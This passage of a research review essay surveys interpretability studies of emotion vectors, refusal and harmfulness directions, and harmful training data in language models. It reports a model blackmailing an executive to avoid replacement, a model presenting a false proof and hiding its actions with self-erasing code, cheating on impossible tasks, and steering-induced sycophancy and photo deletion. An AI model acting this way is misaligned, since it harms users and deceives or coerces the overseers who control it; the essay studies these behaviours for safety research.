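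Intense emotion in one speaker also tended to accompany calmer emotion in the other (a correlation of −0.47), but how pleasant one speaker's emotion was had almost no relationship to how pleasant the other's was (0.07). Claude wrote the dialogues and may have written more convincing ones when assigned two emotions it would usually pair, which could produce some of these patterns.

### What the vectors change

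To test whether the vectors affect the model's choices, Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings. They used the choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as is done for chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.71), while "hostile" had the opposite relationship (−0.74). Steering with "blissful" as the model processed an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303.

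The steering may have worked partly by changing how the model represented the activity. When the researchers steered it strongly towards "blissful" and asked it to describe defrauding elderly people, its description called the fraud delightful and heartwarming. The description still included the victims, but presented robbing them as a way of bringing them joy.

In one experiment, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at an invented company. Alex learns from the company's emails that Kyle Johnson, the new head of technology, is about to restrict or replace it, and that he is having an affair. In the version where Kyle plans restrictions, the "desperate" vector rises sharply at an email in which he begs a colleague to keep quiet because exposure would destroy his marriage. The vector is active again when Alex reasons that it has only minutes left and decides to blackmail him. Anthropic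 describes the vector as representing first Kyle's desperation and then Alex's.

The researchers then steered the model in a version where Kyle is overseeing Alex's replacement. They added or subtracted a vector 5% as large as a typical activation (a strength of 0.05).

| Steering | Responses with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
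| Away from "calm" | 66% |

These results come from an earlier, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5. The released model often recognised the scenario as a test and never blackmailed anyone in it.

Unpleasant emotions don't all have the same effect on blackmail. Steering towards "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common. Steering a little towards "angry" made it more common, but steering a lot made the model expose the affair to the whole company, so it could no longer use the secret as a threat. Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the model then showed fewer moral reservations.

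The results suggest that a model can represent someone's distress and still harm them, though Sofroniew and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. The "desperate" vector was active when the model processed Kyle's plea, but the model then used his secret against him anyway. More activity in that vector made blackmail more likely.

The researchers steered the model throughout the task, so they probably strengthened Alex's desperation along with the model's representation of Kyle's. The result therefore doesn't show that registering Kyle's distress caused the blackmail. A better test would be to steer the model only while it processes Kyle's email, or to steer with the direction for the other speaker's desperation while Alex decides what to do. If the model registers Kyle's distress as a reason not to hurt him, one of these interventions should reduce blackmail.

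A reply can also sound warm without showing concern for the user. In another experiment, a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters and was scared to paint. Without steering, the model suggested that these were coincidences, proposed a way to check, and advised the user to talk to somebody about the anxiety. With steering towards "loving", its reply sounded more affectionate but encouraged the delusion, telling the user to stop fearing their gift and to paint hopeful scenes. Across the test set, steering towards "loving", "happy" or "calm" made the model agree with users more when it shouldn't, while steering away from them made it harsher.

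### What post-training changed

Sofroniew and colleagues compared the finished model with its pretrained version to see what post-training had done. They used the same vectors for both and measured activations just before the assistant's reply. They assumed each vector kept its meaning during post-training and did not check how the directions might have changed.

Most of the pattern existed before post-training. Activations before and after it correlated at 0.83 for neutral prompts and 0.67 for emotionally difficult ones, and "empathetic" was the most active of the 171 vectors both times, on average across the prompts. Post-training increased activity most for "brooding", "gloomy", "reflective" and "vulnerable", and reduced it most for "spiteful", "playful", "exuberant" and "enthusiastic". The changes were similar for both kinds of prompt, so post-training seems to have made the assistant's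 emotional tone more subdued in general.

One prompt came from a user who had stopped talking to most people because they felt only the AI understood them. The "empathetic" and "loving" vectors were highly active in both the pretrained and finished models, and both models expressed concern about the user's isolation. But the pretrained model also said it was honoured by the user's trust and talked about maintaining their special connection, while the finished model called the isolation a warning sign. The finished model's response seems better for the user, but the difference is hard to see in the vectors one might associate with care.

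Harmful tasks show a similar gap. The pretrained model's preferences were mostly like the finished model's, but post-training lowered the ratings of dangerous activities. The rating for helping defraud elderly people fell from 1155 to 583, and the rating for helping stalk an ex-partner fell from 1120 to 596. The two versions' ratings were calculated slightly differently. The activity of the "hostile" vector on these tasks hardly changed. The pretrained model already associated them with hostility, so the stronger aversion after post-training must depend on something other than an increase in this vector's activity.

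### Feelings, situations or words?

Sofroniew and colleagues say that the model has *functional emotions*, meaning that it expresses emotions and behaves in ways modelled on people, and that representations of emotion concepts produce this behaviour. They also say that their results don't show that the model feels anything. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) quotes this statement in assessing several claims to have found something like pleasure and pain inside language models. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly holds that the evidence concerns emotion concepts rather than complete artificial emotions. Functional emotions also differ clearly from human emotions. A language model has no heartbeat or hormones, its emotion vectors apply to any character, and they don't stay active the way a mood does. But since a model can retrieve earlier information through attention, Sofroniew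 and colleagues think that persistence may be the wrong test for a model.

A more fundamental criticism is that the vectors may not represent emotions at all. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) proposes that a model instead represents situations, such as having few options left or being watched. People use emotional language to describe such situations, so a method that starts from 171 emotion words would find directions that partly match those situations. The "desperate" vector, for example, might represent running out of options. The method would also miss any aspect of a situation that those words don't describe.

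Peiris discusses an episode from the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published in April 2026 for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model was trying to prove something unprovable. Its representation of "desperate" rose while it struggled and dropped when it settled on a trivial trick, and "satisfied" rose as it presented a false proof. Peiris finds the satisfaction odd, since the model had achieved nothing. But a person who thought the proof worked, or was glad to be finished, might feel satisfied too, so this episode doesn't favour either reading much.

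Another finding in the system card is stronger evidence. Steering with positive emotions made the model take more destructive actions, while steering with negative emotions made it more careful. A direction for perfectionism, which is a trait and not an emotion, also made it more careful. The directions that increased care might work by making the model treat the situation as risky. Peiris also points out that steering Sonnet 4.5 towards "desperate" made it cheat more on impossible programming tasks without any visible desperation in its writing. This is a weaker argument, because people often act out of desperation while appearing calm.

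Anthropic could test the proposal on episodes in which Mythos Preview hid what it was doing, for example by writing code that erased itself. The system card reports that features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active in these episodes, but gives no results for the emotion vectors. If the emotion vectors were inactive, a monitor relying on them could miss calculated deception.

The effects of steering may also depend more on words than on emotions or situations. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* suggests that steering a model along the valence and arousal directions makes certain words more likely, and that those words change its behaviour. For instance, increasing "desperate" activity could make a model write that something is urgent, and the rest of its reasoning could follow from that. This explanation fits the frantic blackmail transcripts well, but it fits the composed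 cheating on programming tasks less well.

The Tylenol result is compatible with Peiris's view, because the user is in danger but doesn't feel afraid. The texts about two people fit an emotion code better, since the model retrieves a different feeling for each person. But those texts name the feelings, so the model could be retrieving little more than the word. A sharper test would describe someone who doesn't feel what most people would in their situation, without naming any emotion. For example, Maria and her sister might stand on the same narrow ledge, Maria humming and leaning out to admire the view while her sister grips the rock and can't look down. If the vectors represent what each woman feels, the "terrified" vector should become active when the text returns to the sister and stay low when it returns to Maria. If they represent the situation, it should be about equally active for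 both.

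## Do models represent harm to people, or only what they should refuse?

A probe that separates harmful requests from harmless ones could be detecting danger to someone, as in a question about how to injure Maria. It could instead be detecting a topic that developers forbid, such as copying films illegally, whether or not anybody gets hurt. Or it could be detecting that the model is about to refuse. The three tend to occur together in the requests researchers usually test, so a high score doesn't show which one the probe detects. Only the first would show that a model represents something as bad for a person. The Tylenol experiment suggests that a model can represent danger to a user, but it didn't separate that danger from the reply the model was preparing.

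### The refusal direction

In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. According to *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), they took the difference between the model's average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, and chose the layer where this direction best separated the two sets. Removing the direction made models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

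The harmful prompts were also the ones the models refused, so the direction could represent either harmfulness or refusal. Later researchers often assumed that it represented harmfulness and that a model without it would treat a dangerous request as safe.

The wording of a text also affects this direction. In eight models, *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) found that harm-related wording made refusal more likely than neutral wording did. Subtracting the shift this wording caused in the activations just before the reply removed between 41% and 92% of the increase. Subtracting random directions of the same size had almost no effect. So a model may refuse partly because of how a request is worded. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) questions whether one refusal direction is enough, and calculates separate ones for different kinds of request.

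### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after each user message to mark its end and the start of the assistant's turn. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last added token, just before the reply. The model has processed the whole request by either position, so both can carry information about it. Leaving out the added tokens reduced refusals of harmful requests from 96–100% to 59–85% in three chat models, which suggests that much of the refusal signal forms at those tokens.

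The models' mistakes provide the best evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate. A model sometimes answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Llama 3, for example, refused to explain the easiest way to "sever my employment with a company". For each model, Zhao and colleagues calculated the average activation for harmful requests it refused and for harmless requests it answered. They then scored each mistake by its similarity to the two averages:

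score = similarity to refused harmful requests − similarity to answered harmless requests

If a mistake has a similarity of 0.7 to the first average and 0.4 to the second, its score is 0.3, which puts it closer to the harmful requests. At the last token of the request, the mistakes mostly fell on the side that matched their harmfulness. The question about leaving a job would fall on the harmless side there, even though the model was going to refuse it. At the last token before the reply, the mistakes instead fell on the side that matched whether the model refused.

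The difference between the averages at the end of the request is the harmfulness direction, and the difference just before the reply is the refusal direction. Their cosine similarity was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. This is weaker evidence than the mistakes, because largely the same requests define both directions, and a model might represent one property differently at two tokens. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) shows how much the position matters. In GPT-OSS-20B, harm and refusal directions taken from the same token had a similarity of 0.977, because overlapping sets of requests defined them. The harm direction's similarity to a refusal direction from later in the process was 0.16.

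Steering with either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals up to 94% of the time and the refusal direction up to 100%, though the harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. To tell the two directions apart, Zhao and colleagues added a question after each request asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. The right answer for a harmless request is therefore "No", which is also how a refusal might begin.

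| Request | Answer without steering | Effect of the harmfulness direction | Effect of the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, steered towards the direction | "No" | More answers of "Certainly" | Mostly still "No" |
| Harmful, steered away from the direction | "Certainly" | More answers of "No" | Mostly still "Certainly" |

The harmfulness direction therefore changed the model's judgement of the request, while the refusal direction mainly made the model more likely to say no. Some of this difference could come from where the researchers steered. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to every token, including the question, because it had little effect otherwise.

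The effect also needs more replication. Reblitz-Richardson reversed 33% of judgements in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B by steering with a harm direction. A stricter test on Llama matched the steering strength to that of a random direction, and the harm direction then reversed none. The evidence that the direction affects judgements is stronger for Qwen than for Llama.

### Layers and model families

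The similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions varies by layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the directions are most similar around layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B and become less similar in later layers. In Qwen-2.5-7B, their similarity stays between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network and rises at the last layer. A harmfulness probe in the middle of Llama may therefore partly detect refusal, while one in a later layer is less likely to.

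Chua and colleagues also looked for the two directions while the models were replying. They averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of each reply, then found the harmfulness direction by comparing harmful replies with harmless ones, and the refusal direction by comparing refusals with harmful replies. In Llama, the similarity between the two directions fell from 0.45 at layer 12 to 0.27 at layer 27. In Qwen, it rose from 0.42 to 0.69. The directions therefore separate in Llama's late layers, but in Qwen's that separation disappears once the model is replying.

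Chua and colleagues extended the analysis to Mistral, Phi-3 and Gemma 2. In all five families, the direction for harmfulness in a request was positively aligned with the direction for harmfulness in a reply, and the two refusal directions were also positively aligned. Harmfulness and refusal in the request were separated to varying degrees, most clearly in Llama and Gemma. Chua and colleagues describe Qwen as one of the two families in which harmfulness and refusal are most entangled, which conflicts with the low similarities they report for it elsewhere. The evidence that harmfulness and refusal have distinguishable representations is stronger than the evidence for any account of how a typical model arranges them. When someone gets a model to comply with a harmful request, the model can still represent the request as harmful.

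### Danger to someone, or a forbidden topic?

A representation of harmfulness that is separate from refusal might still be a list of forbidden topics. Zhao and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction for each category in a dataset of harmful requests. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 to those for other categories. The refusal direction for the same category had an average similarity of 0.89 to the other refusal directions. So the model's representation of harmfulness varies more between categories than its representation of refusal.

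They then tested whether one category's direction works on another. They asked Qwen2 whether requests involving hate, harassment or violence could cause harm, while steering it away from harmfulness. At the best layer, the category's own direction and the direction for adult content both made the model answer "No" every time. The direction for political campaigning did so 32% of the time, and the average of all categories' directions did so 52% of the time.

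Zhao and colleagues interpret the differences between categories as evidence that models have a fine-grained understanding of risk. The differences might also reflect the categories' topics. If the directions represent danger to people, the political one should have a weak effect, as it did, because political campaigning often has no particular victim. But much adult content has no victim either, and its direction worked as well as the one for violence. The categories are too broad to settle this, because harassment can be sexual and adult content can involve abuse.

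The harmfulness direction also seems tied to requests. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from it and tested it on a public moderation dataset, where many of the texts are not clear requests. The detector based on Qwen2 caught 37% of violent texts and 40% of hateful ones. When they added a few examples from the relevant category to its training data, it caught 88% and 92%. Qwen2's activations therefore contained enough information to recognise these texts. The original direction missed most of them because it came from requests for help with something harmful, which differ from threats and insults.

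### Moral judgement before and after post-training

Models might represent harm to people as part of a broader representation of right and wrong. Reblitz-Richardson looked for such a representation in OLMo-3, whose developer, Ai2, has released versions from throughout its training. The study compared the model's activations for moral and neutral texts from three sources, including fables and ethical scenarios. This gave three directions, which together form what the study calls the moral subspace.

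A linear probe for moral content was 100% accurate at all 25 stages tested, both before and after post-training. During pretraining, the similarity between the moral directions and their final pretrained form rose from 0.869 at step 1,000 to 0.999. The first stage of post-training turned them by about 40 degrees, to a similarity of 0.757, and later stages left them almost unchanged. For the refusal direction, the closest equivalent in the pretrained model had a similarity of 0.155 to the final one, compared with at most about 0.07 for most matched random directions. Post-training therefore seems to have built refusal mostly from scratch, while the moral content came from pretraining.

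The probe might only detect that a text is about how people behave, because the directions come from a contrast between moral and neutral texts. Its perfect scores therefore don't show that the pretrained model could judge right from wrong. Because the probe scores 100% at every stage, the scores also can't show any improvement between stages.

In moral foundations theory, psychologists distinguish concerns that protect individuals, such as care and fairness, from concerns that hold groups together, such as loyalty and authority. Hitting Maria violates the first kind of concern, and insulting a flag violates the second. Reblitz-Richardson didn't find this distinction in the model's activations. The directions for the foundations were all positively related, with an average similarity of 0.23 to 0.27, and one dimension explained 38% of the variation, compared with 18% for random directions.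 The model may represent moral matters in general without representing harm to people separately. But there are only a few foundations to compare, so the test could have missed a real division.

Moral judgement and refusal may also use different information. Reblitz-Richardson studied this using 42 pairs of matched requests that lead to opposite moral judgements. Copying activations from one request to the other changed both the model's leaning towards approval or disapproval and its leaning towards refusal. Reblitz-Richardson then copied only the part of the activations that lay along a few moral directions, to see how much of each change remained.

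| Moral directions copied | Share of the change in moral judgement | Share of the change in refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Copying more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgement. For refusal, the harm direction alone reproduced 33% of the change, and adding the other moral directions did not increase the effect. About three quarters of the information that affected refusal lay outside the moral directions. However, the sample was small, and the confidence interval for a closely related comparison between judgement and refusal included zero. OLMo-3 is also a poor model for studying refusal, because it refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in one test.

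In Llama-3.1-8B, moral directions reproduced 85% of the change in refusal and 79% of the change in judgement, while the harm direction alone reproduced 59% of the change in refusal. Removing refusal from Llama lowered its accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, but removing random directions barely affected it. In OLMo-3, removing refusal left accuracy almost unchanged, so whether refusal depends on wider moral content seems to vary between models. All these results come from one researcher's preprint.

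Moral probes can also fail when the context changes. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found an "ethics" direction using questions with no conversation before them. After the researchers told the model that it was opposite day, the direction reversed over the following turns, and unethical answers scored as ethical. The probe had learned something closer to which answer the conversation called for. A harmfulness probe could have the same weakness if it learned which requests an assistant is supposed to disapprove of.

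### Does the code contain a victim?

A representation of harm to a particular person has to include who did what to whom, since "Maria hit Tom" and "Tom hit Maria" have different victims.

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, tested whether models learn this from predicting words alone. They used four pretrained models: BERT and GPT-2 Small, with just over 100 million weights each, and Llama 2 and Persimmon, with 7 and 8 billion. For 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author", they wrote a passive version with the same meaning ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and a version with the roles swapped ("The author saved the lawyer"). They then compared the models' activations for whole sentences, taken from a single token, usually the final full stop.

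In all four models, the original sentence was more similar to the one with the roles swapped than to the passive one with the same meaning. The 117 people who rated the sentences found the passive one more similar. So the models' activations at this token mostly reflected grammar rather than who saved whom.

The roles might still have been present in a small part of the activations. To check, Denning and colleagues wrote 1,200 sentences about someone giving something to someone else, in twelve grammatical forms, such as "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". They trained classifiers to tell whether two sentences had the same giver and receiver, then tested them on grammatical forms left out of training. Accuracy was mostly below 60%, and guessing would give 50%. The best results came from a layer of GPT-2, but accuracy there ranged from 32% to nearly 100% depending on the forms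 tested, so the classifier had probably learned something about grammar.

One attention head in BERT did much better, at 79%. An attention head is a component that controls how much information each word takes from the others. In this head, the verb took more information from the person who acted than from the person acted upon, in most grammatical forms. The models can therefore identify who did what to whom, though this has little influence on the activation for the whole sentence. Denning and colleagues analysed attention heads only in BERT, and they didn't test whether this head affects the model's predictions.

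This is a problem for the harmfulness direction, which researchers also read from a single token at the end of the text. If that token's activation mostly lacks the roles, the direction might represent "violence" or "poison" without specifying a victim. However, the models in this study were small or old and had no post-training. Newer models may also store roles at the words for the people involved. For example, Llama-3-70B uses labels at individual words to track which character filled which cup. Asking a model about the victim, so that it retrieves those labels, might show that it represents who is harmed even when its harmfulness direction does not.

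### The same words with a different victim

The closest available tests concern pain rather than harmfulness. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) found a pain direction in 25 open models by comparing descriptions of pain, including grief and humiliation, with controls such as descriptions of fear, anger, bad events and harmless bodily sensations. The direction separated pain from these controls well in both pretrained and post-trained models.

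They also tested the direction on descriptions of painless injuries. On a standardised scale, sentences about pain scored between 0.7 and 0.9, and sentences about painless injuries between −0.4 and 0.3. The painless injuries still scored higher than the other controls, so the direction responds a little to injury itself, but much more to what the person feels. A direction that only tracked violent or forbidden topics wouldn't produce this difference.

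A sentence's score along the direction also depends on whose pain it describes. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, compared matched first-person and third-person sentences in Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. After allowing for the effect of the pronouns, first-person pain scored about twice as high as third-person pain. But directions built separately from the two kinds of sentence had a similarity of 0.63 to 0.73, so most of what they represent is shared.

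For another test, Ferrara wrote 20 insults and threats and put each one in three contexts that changed only its target. Someone said it to the assistant, someone was about to say it to a coworker, or the user's partner said it to the user. To cancel the effect of the surrounding words, Ferrara measured each score relative to neutral requests in the same context.

Scores differed by target, but the ranking changed with depth. Harm to the assistant scored highest in 15 of 64 layers in the 32-billion-weight Qwen, most of them early, and in 6 of 28 layers in the smaller Qwen and 3 of 32 in Llama. Harm to the coworker or the user scored higher in most layers from the middle of each network onwards. This partly contradicts Tagliabue and colleagues, who reported that the pain direction responds to harm aimed at the model but not to a user's suffering. They used different scenarios and looked at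 middle layers. Each target had only one type of context, so the scores might also reflect something about coworkers and partners in general.

These results suggest that models represent pain in a way that depends partly on who has it. This representation seems to have little to do with refusal. Ferrara found that the pain direction had little similarity to a direction that separates declined requests from benign ones (0.05 in Llama and 0.10 in the smaller Qwen). Steering the larger Qwen towards pain also didn't make it more careful with people. When offered a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in at least 80% of trials, compared with 16 to 29% when steered towards sadness. As with the "desperate" vector, the steering may have affected the character the model was playing more than its representation of the user.

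Other studies vary the victim but measure only behaviour. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) uses 300 pairs of prompts that differ only in how they describe the victim's relationship. This design can show whether a chatbot protects a partner less than a stranger, but not whether the model represents the harm as smaller or has learned different rules about when to refuse. No study seems to have run similar tests on activations, varying only whether the victim consents or whether the event is fictional. Such tests would help show whether models distinguish a boxing match from an assault, and a murder in a novel from a real one.

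### Whose harm registers less?

Ferrara's first-person result means that a model's representation of pain can respond less strongly when the same pain belongs to someone other than the speaker. This difference between speakers and the people they talk about may not extend to differences between social groups.

The moderation dataset contains a more worrying example. Among the hateful texts, Zhao and colleagues' detector for Qwen2 gave one of the lowest harmfulness scores to a passage that calls capitalism a system made by and for Jews, and one of the highest to a post wishing that a natural disaster would kill atheists. The more likely explanation is that the second text mentions killing, while the first presents its hatred as an argument about economics. But the model may also represent hatred of Jews less strongly. The two texts differ in too many ways to show which explanation is right.

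A fair test would change only the group named in a sentence. It would need many sentences and groups, because a name such as "atheists" brings its own associations from the training data. The same method could compare a flood in the user's town with one on another continent, or a kicked child with a kicked dog. The dog might score lower even if the model represents its pain well, because the model may have learned that people judge cruelty to animals less severely.

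### Maria on the ladder

One pair of texts could separate harm to a person from a forbidden topic:

- "Maria is on the ladder and the mannequin is in the van. The ladder collapses."
- "The mannequin is on the ladder and Maria is in the van. The ladder collapses."

The two texts use the same words and neither contains a request to refuse, but only the first describes a person getting hurt. Researchers would compare their harmfulness scores at the final full stop. As a control, they would also include requests for help copying a film illegally, some that the model refuses and some that it answers.

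| Text | Score if the code tracks danger to someone | Score if it tracks forbidden topics | Score if it tracks refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria is on the ladder | High | Low | Low |
| The mannequin is on the ladder | Low | Low | Low |
| Illegal copying, which the model refuses | Low | High | High |
| Illegal copying, which the model answers | Low | High | Low |

The harmfulness direction would have to come from requests that don't involve accidents, so that it couldn't contain a memorised link between ladders and injuries. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) takes a similar precaution. It tests whether the ordinary refusal direction predicts when models refuse users who disclose suicidal thoughts, and it computes that direction without any requests about suicide or self-harm.

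The researchers would need many people, objects and accidents. They would also have to vary the grammar, as Denning and colleagues did, because a probe could otherwise succeed by detecting that "Maria" comes just before "ladder". If both texts scored low, the direction might only work on requests. A probe trained on other accidents could then show whether the model represents the victim somewhere else.

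A high score for Maria would show only a correlation. To test whether the model uses the direction, researchers could add it while the model reads about the mannequin, then ask whether anyone needs an ambulance. If the answer changes from no to yes, and a random direction of the same size has no such effect, the model uses the direction when it judges whether a person is hurt. Researchers could then put a stuntwoman who has agreed to fall, a film character, a dog or a stranger in another country on the ladder, and measure how much the score drops for each.

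## What does harmful text in the training data teach a model?

A model that can tell Maria on the ladder from the mannequin learned what a fall does to a person from text in which people get hurt. After an assault, the victim may describe it on a support forum, while the attacker boasts about it on another site. A newspaper reports the arrest, a court sets out who did what, and a novelist may write a similar scene from either person's point of view. To predict what the victim and the attacker write next, a model has to anticipate the victim's fear and shame and the attacker's excuses and contempt. It could learn the facts of the assault from either account, but might learn a different attitude towards it from each.

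### How much of a corpus is about harm?

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label a million pages each from Common Crawl, a largely unfiltered archive of the web, and from C4 and FineWeb, which are cleaned-up versions for training models. They counted a page as *toxic* if it promoted harm, for example by encouraging self-harm, and as *topical* if it discussed harm without promoting it, as a report on a riot does.

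| Dataset | Toxic pages | Topical pages | Toxic: hate and violence only | Topical: hate and violence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% | 0.3% | 3.5% |

More than half of Common Crawl's toxic pages were sexual, mostly pornography. Pages that discuss hate and violence outnumbered pages that promote them by about six to one in Common Crawl and about ten to one in the cleaned datasets, which keep more news, health and law pages. But GPT-4o, which labelled the pages, found only 61% of those that experts labelled as promoting hate or violence, partly because it sometimes confused pages that report hate with pages that spread it.

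The audit doesn't identify who wrote the pages. A survivor's testimony and a court report could both count as topical, and no audit seems to give separate shares for testimony, perpetrators' writing, court reports and fiction. The totals also depend heavily on the definition. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) cites an audit that used the much broader definition in European data protection law and put 155 million of a billion Common Crawl addresses in sensitive categories.

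Mendu and colleagues also had six pretrained models continue extracts from web pages. The continuations were labeled toxic about 12% of the time when the extract was safe or topical, and 76% of the time when it was toxic. But for the toxic extracts, GPT-4o judged the extract and continuation together, so the extract alone could have caused the label.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Many developers filter toxic text out of their training data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added it instead in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and varied 4chan's share of the total from 0 to 25%.

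Training on more 4chan data made the model better at recognising toxic statements about minorities. Li and colleagues also trained linear probes for toxicity on each attention head. With 25% 4chan data, the probes were on average only about one percentage point more accurate than with none, but more heads had very accurate probes, and steering relies on those heads.

They then steered 30 heads away from toxicity while the models generated text. In this comparison, toxicity is an automatic rating from 0 to 100. Loss is the model's prediction error on ordinary text, which rises if steering damages its general abilities. DPO is a common post-training method that uses pairs of better and worse answers.

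| Treatment | C4 only: toxicity | C4 only: loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data wrote more toxic text than the other model. But weak steering lowered toxicity by 33 points in the 4chan model and by 5 in the other, while raising the loss by only 0.03 in both. Steering worked best when 4chan made up 10% of the training data and less well at higher shares.

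The advantage was smaller in other comparisons. On a second set of prompts, medium steering lowered the 4chan model's toxicity to 14.3 with a loss of 2.85, and strong steering lowered the C4 model's to 13.3 with a loss of 2.88, almost the same trade-off. Fine-tuning on example answers left the two models less than two points apart on the first set. So toxic training data made toxicity easier to reduce, but the size of the effect depended on the method and the test.

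### Why rare features are hard to remove

Li and colleagues base their explanation on the fact that a network has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so some of the features' directions overlap. They measure a feature's *entanglement* by its largest absolute cosine similarity to any other feature. If the toxicity direction had a similarity of 0.8 to the slang direction, removing 5 units of toxicity would also remove 4 units of slang. With a similarity of 0.2, it would remove only 1 unit of slang.

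They tested this on a tiny network with four dimensions and twelve features, each a particular repeating sequence. With twelve directions in four dimensions, at least one pair must have a similarity of √((12 − 4)/(11 × 4)), or about 0.43, or more, so some entanglement was unavoidable. When one group of sequences was rare in the training data, its features were more entangled than the rest. As the researchers added examples of those sequences, their entanglement fell towards the average. By analogy, a model trained on little abuse might represent it along a direction that it mostly uses for something else. The evidence for this in Olmo is less direct, mainly the better probes and the more effective steering.

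The experiment also provides less evidence about harm to people than the paper's title might suggest. Li and colleagues treat C4 as almost free of toxic text, but Mendu and colleagues classify 2.1% of its pages as toxic and another 6.8% as discussing harm. Every version of the model was therefore trained on many accounts of people getting hurt. The versions differed in the amount of hostile forum talk, which probably contains far more insults than descriptions of how it feels to receive them. The models trained on 4chan text got better at recognising hostility, but they may not have learned anything more about its victims.

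### Removing dangerous know-how

The strongest case for filtering comes from dangerous technical knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights, some of them on data filtered to remove text about biology relevant to weapons. Their strictest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8.4% of the main training documents. The models trained on the filtered data did much worse on questions about this biology, but not on tests of general ability.

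The filtered models also resisted relearning the knowledge during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the relevant biology. This was over ten times as much training as models could withstand when their developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining. But the filtered models could still use the information if it was in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for knowledge but not for propensities. A laboratory technique is precise and appears in few documents, so a model that isn't trained on them can't easily work it out, whereas being abusive doesn't require precise knowledge. This would explain why filtering worked for biology while toxic data helped Olmo, but no single experiment has compared the two kinds of filtering, so it remains a hypothesis. Removing dangerous knowledge also may not be enough to prevent dangerous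 behaviour. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues, based on small models trained on an invented world of drugs and their effects, that unsafe behaviour can arise from safe data alone.

### Removing accounts of suffering

A post by someone who survived a poisoning describes what the poison did and how it felt, but not how to make it. A model might need that description to recognise that a user is in danger, so removing such posts is a different intervention from removing recipes for poison. A filter that looks for violent or distressing words would remove many victims' accounts along with threats, since both use the same words. Mendu and colleagues similarly criticise moderation tools for flagging articles on suicide prevention.

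*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tested a broad filter of this kind. The researchers scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of it. After post-training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. The researchers then fine-tuned them on school maths problems, which tends to weaken refusals, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

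| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Everything | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Training on only the safest text made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues think the model hadn't learned how to respond to unsafe text because it had never seen any. The later improvements are larger, but they don't all support this explanation, since a model that practises refusing during pretraining may refuse more often simply from the practice.

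Rewriting harmful text can also remove facts a model would otherwise learn. One of the texts they rewrote is a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, which mentions three Black victims, two still hanging and the third on the ground. In the rewritten version, a child asks about a picture of people hanging from trees, and a parent explains that racism once led people to do "very hurtful things". The rewrite condemns the killings more clearly, but its opening leaves out the town, the year and the number of people killed. A model trained on many such rewrites might learn that lynching was wrong while learning less about what happened to the men, and counting the model's refusals wouldn't reveal that gap.

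### Stories about AI

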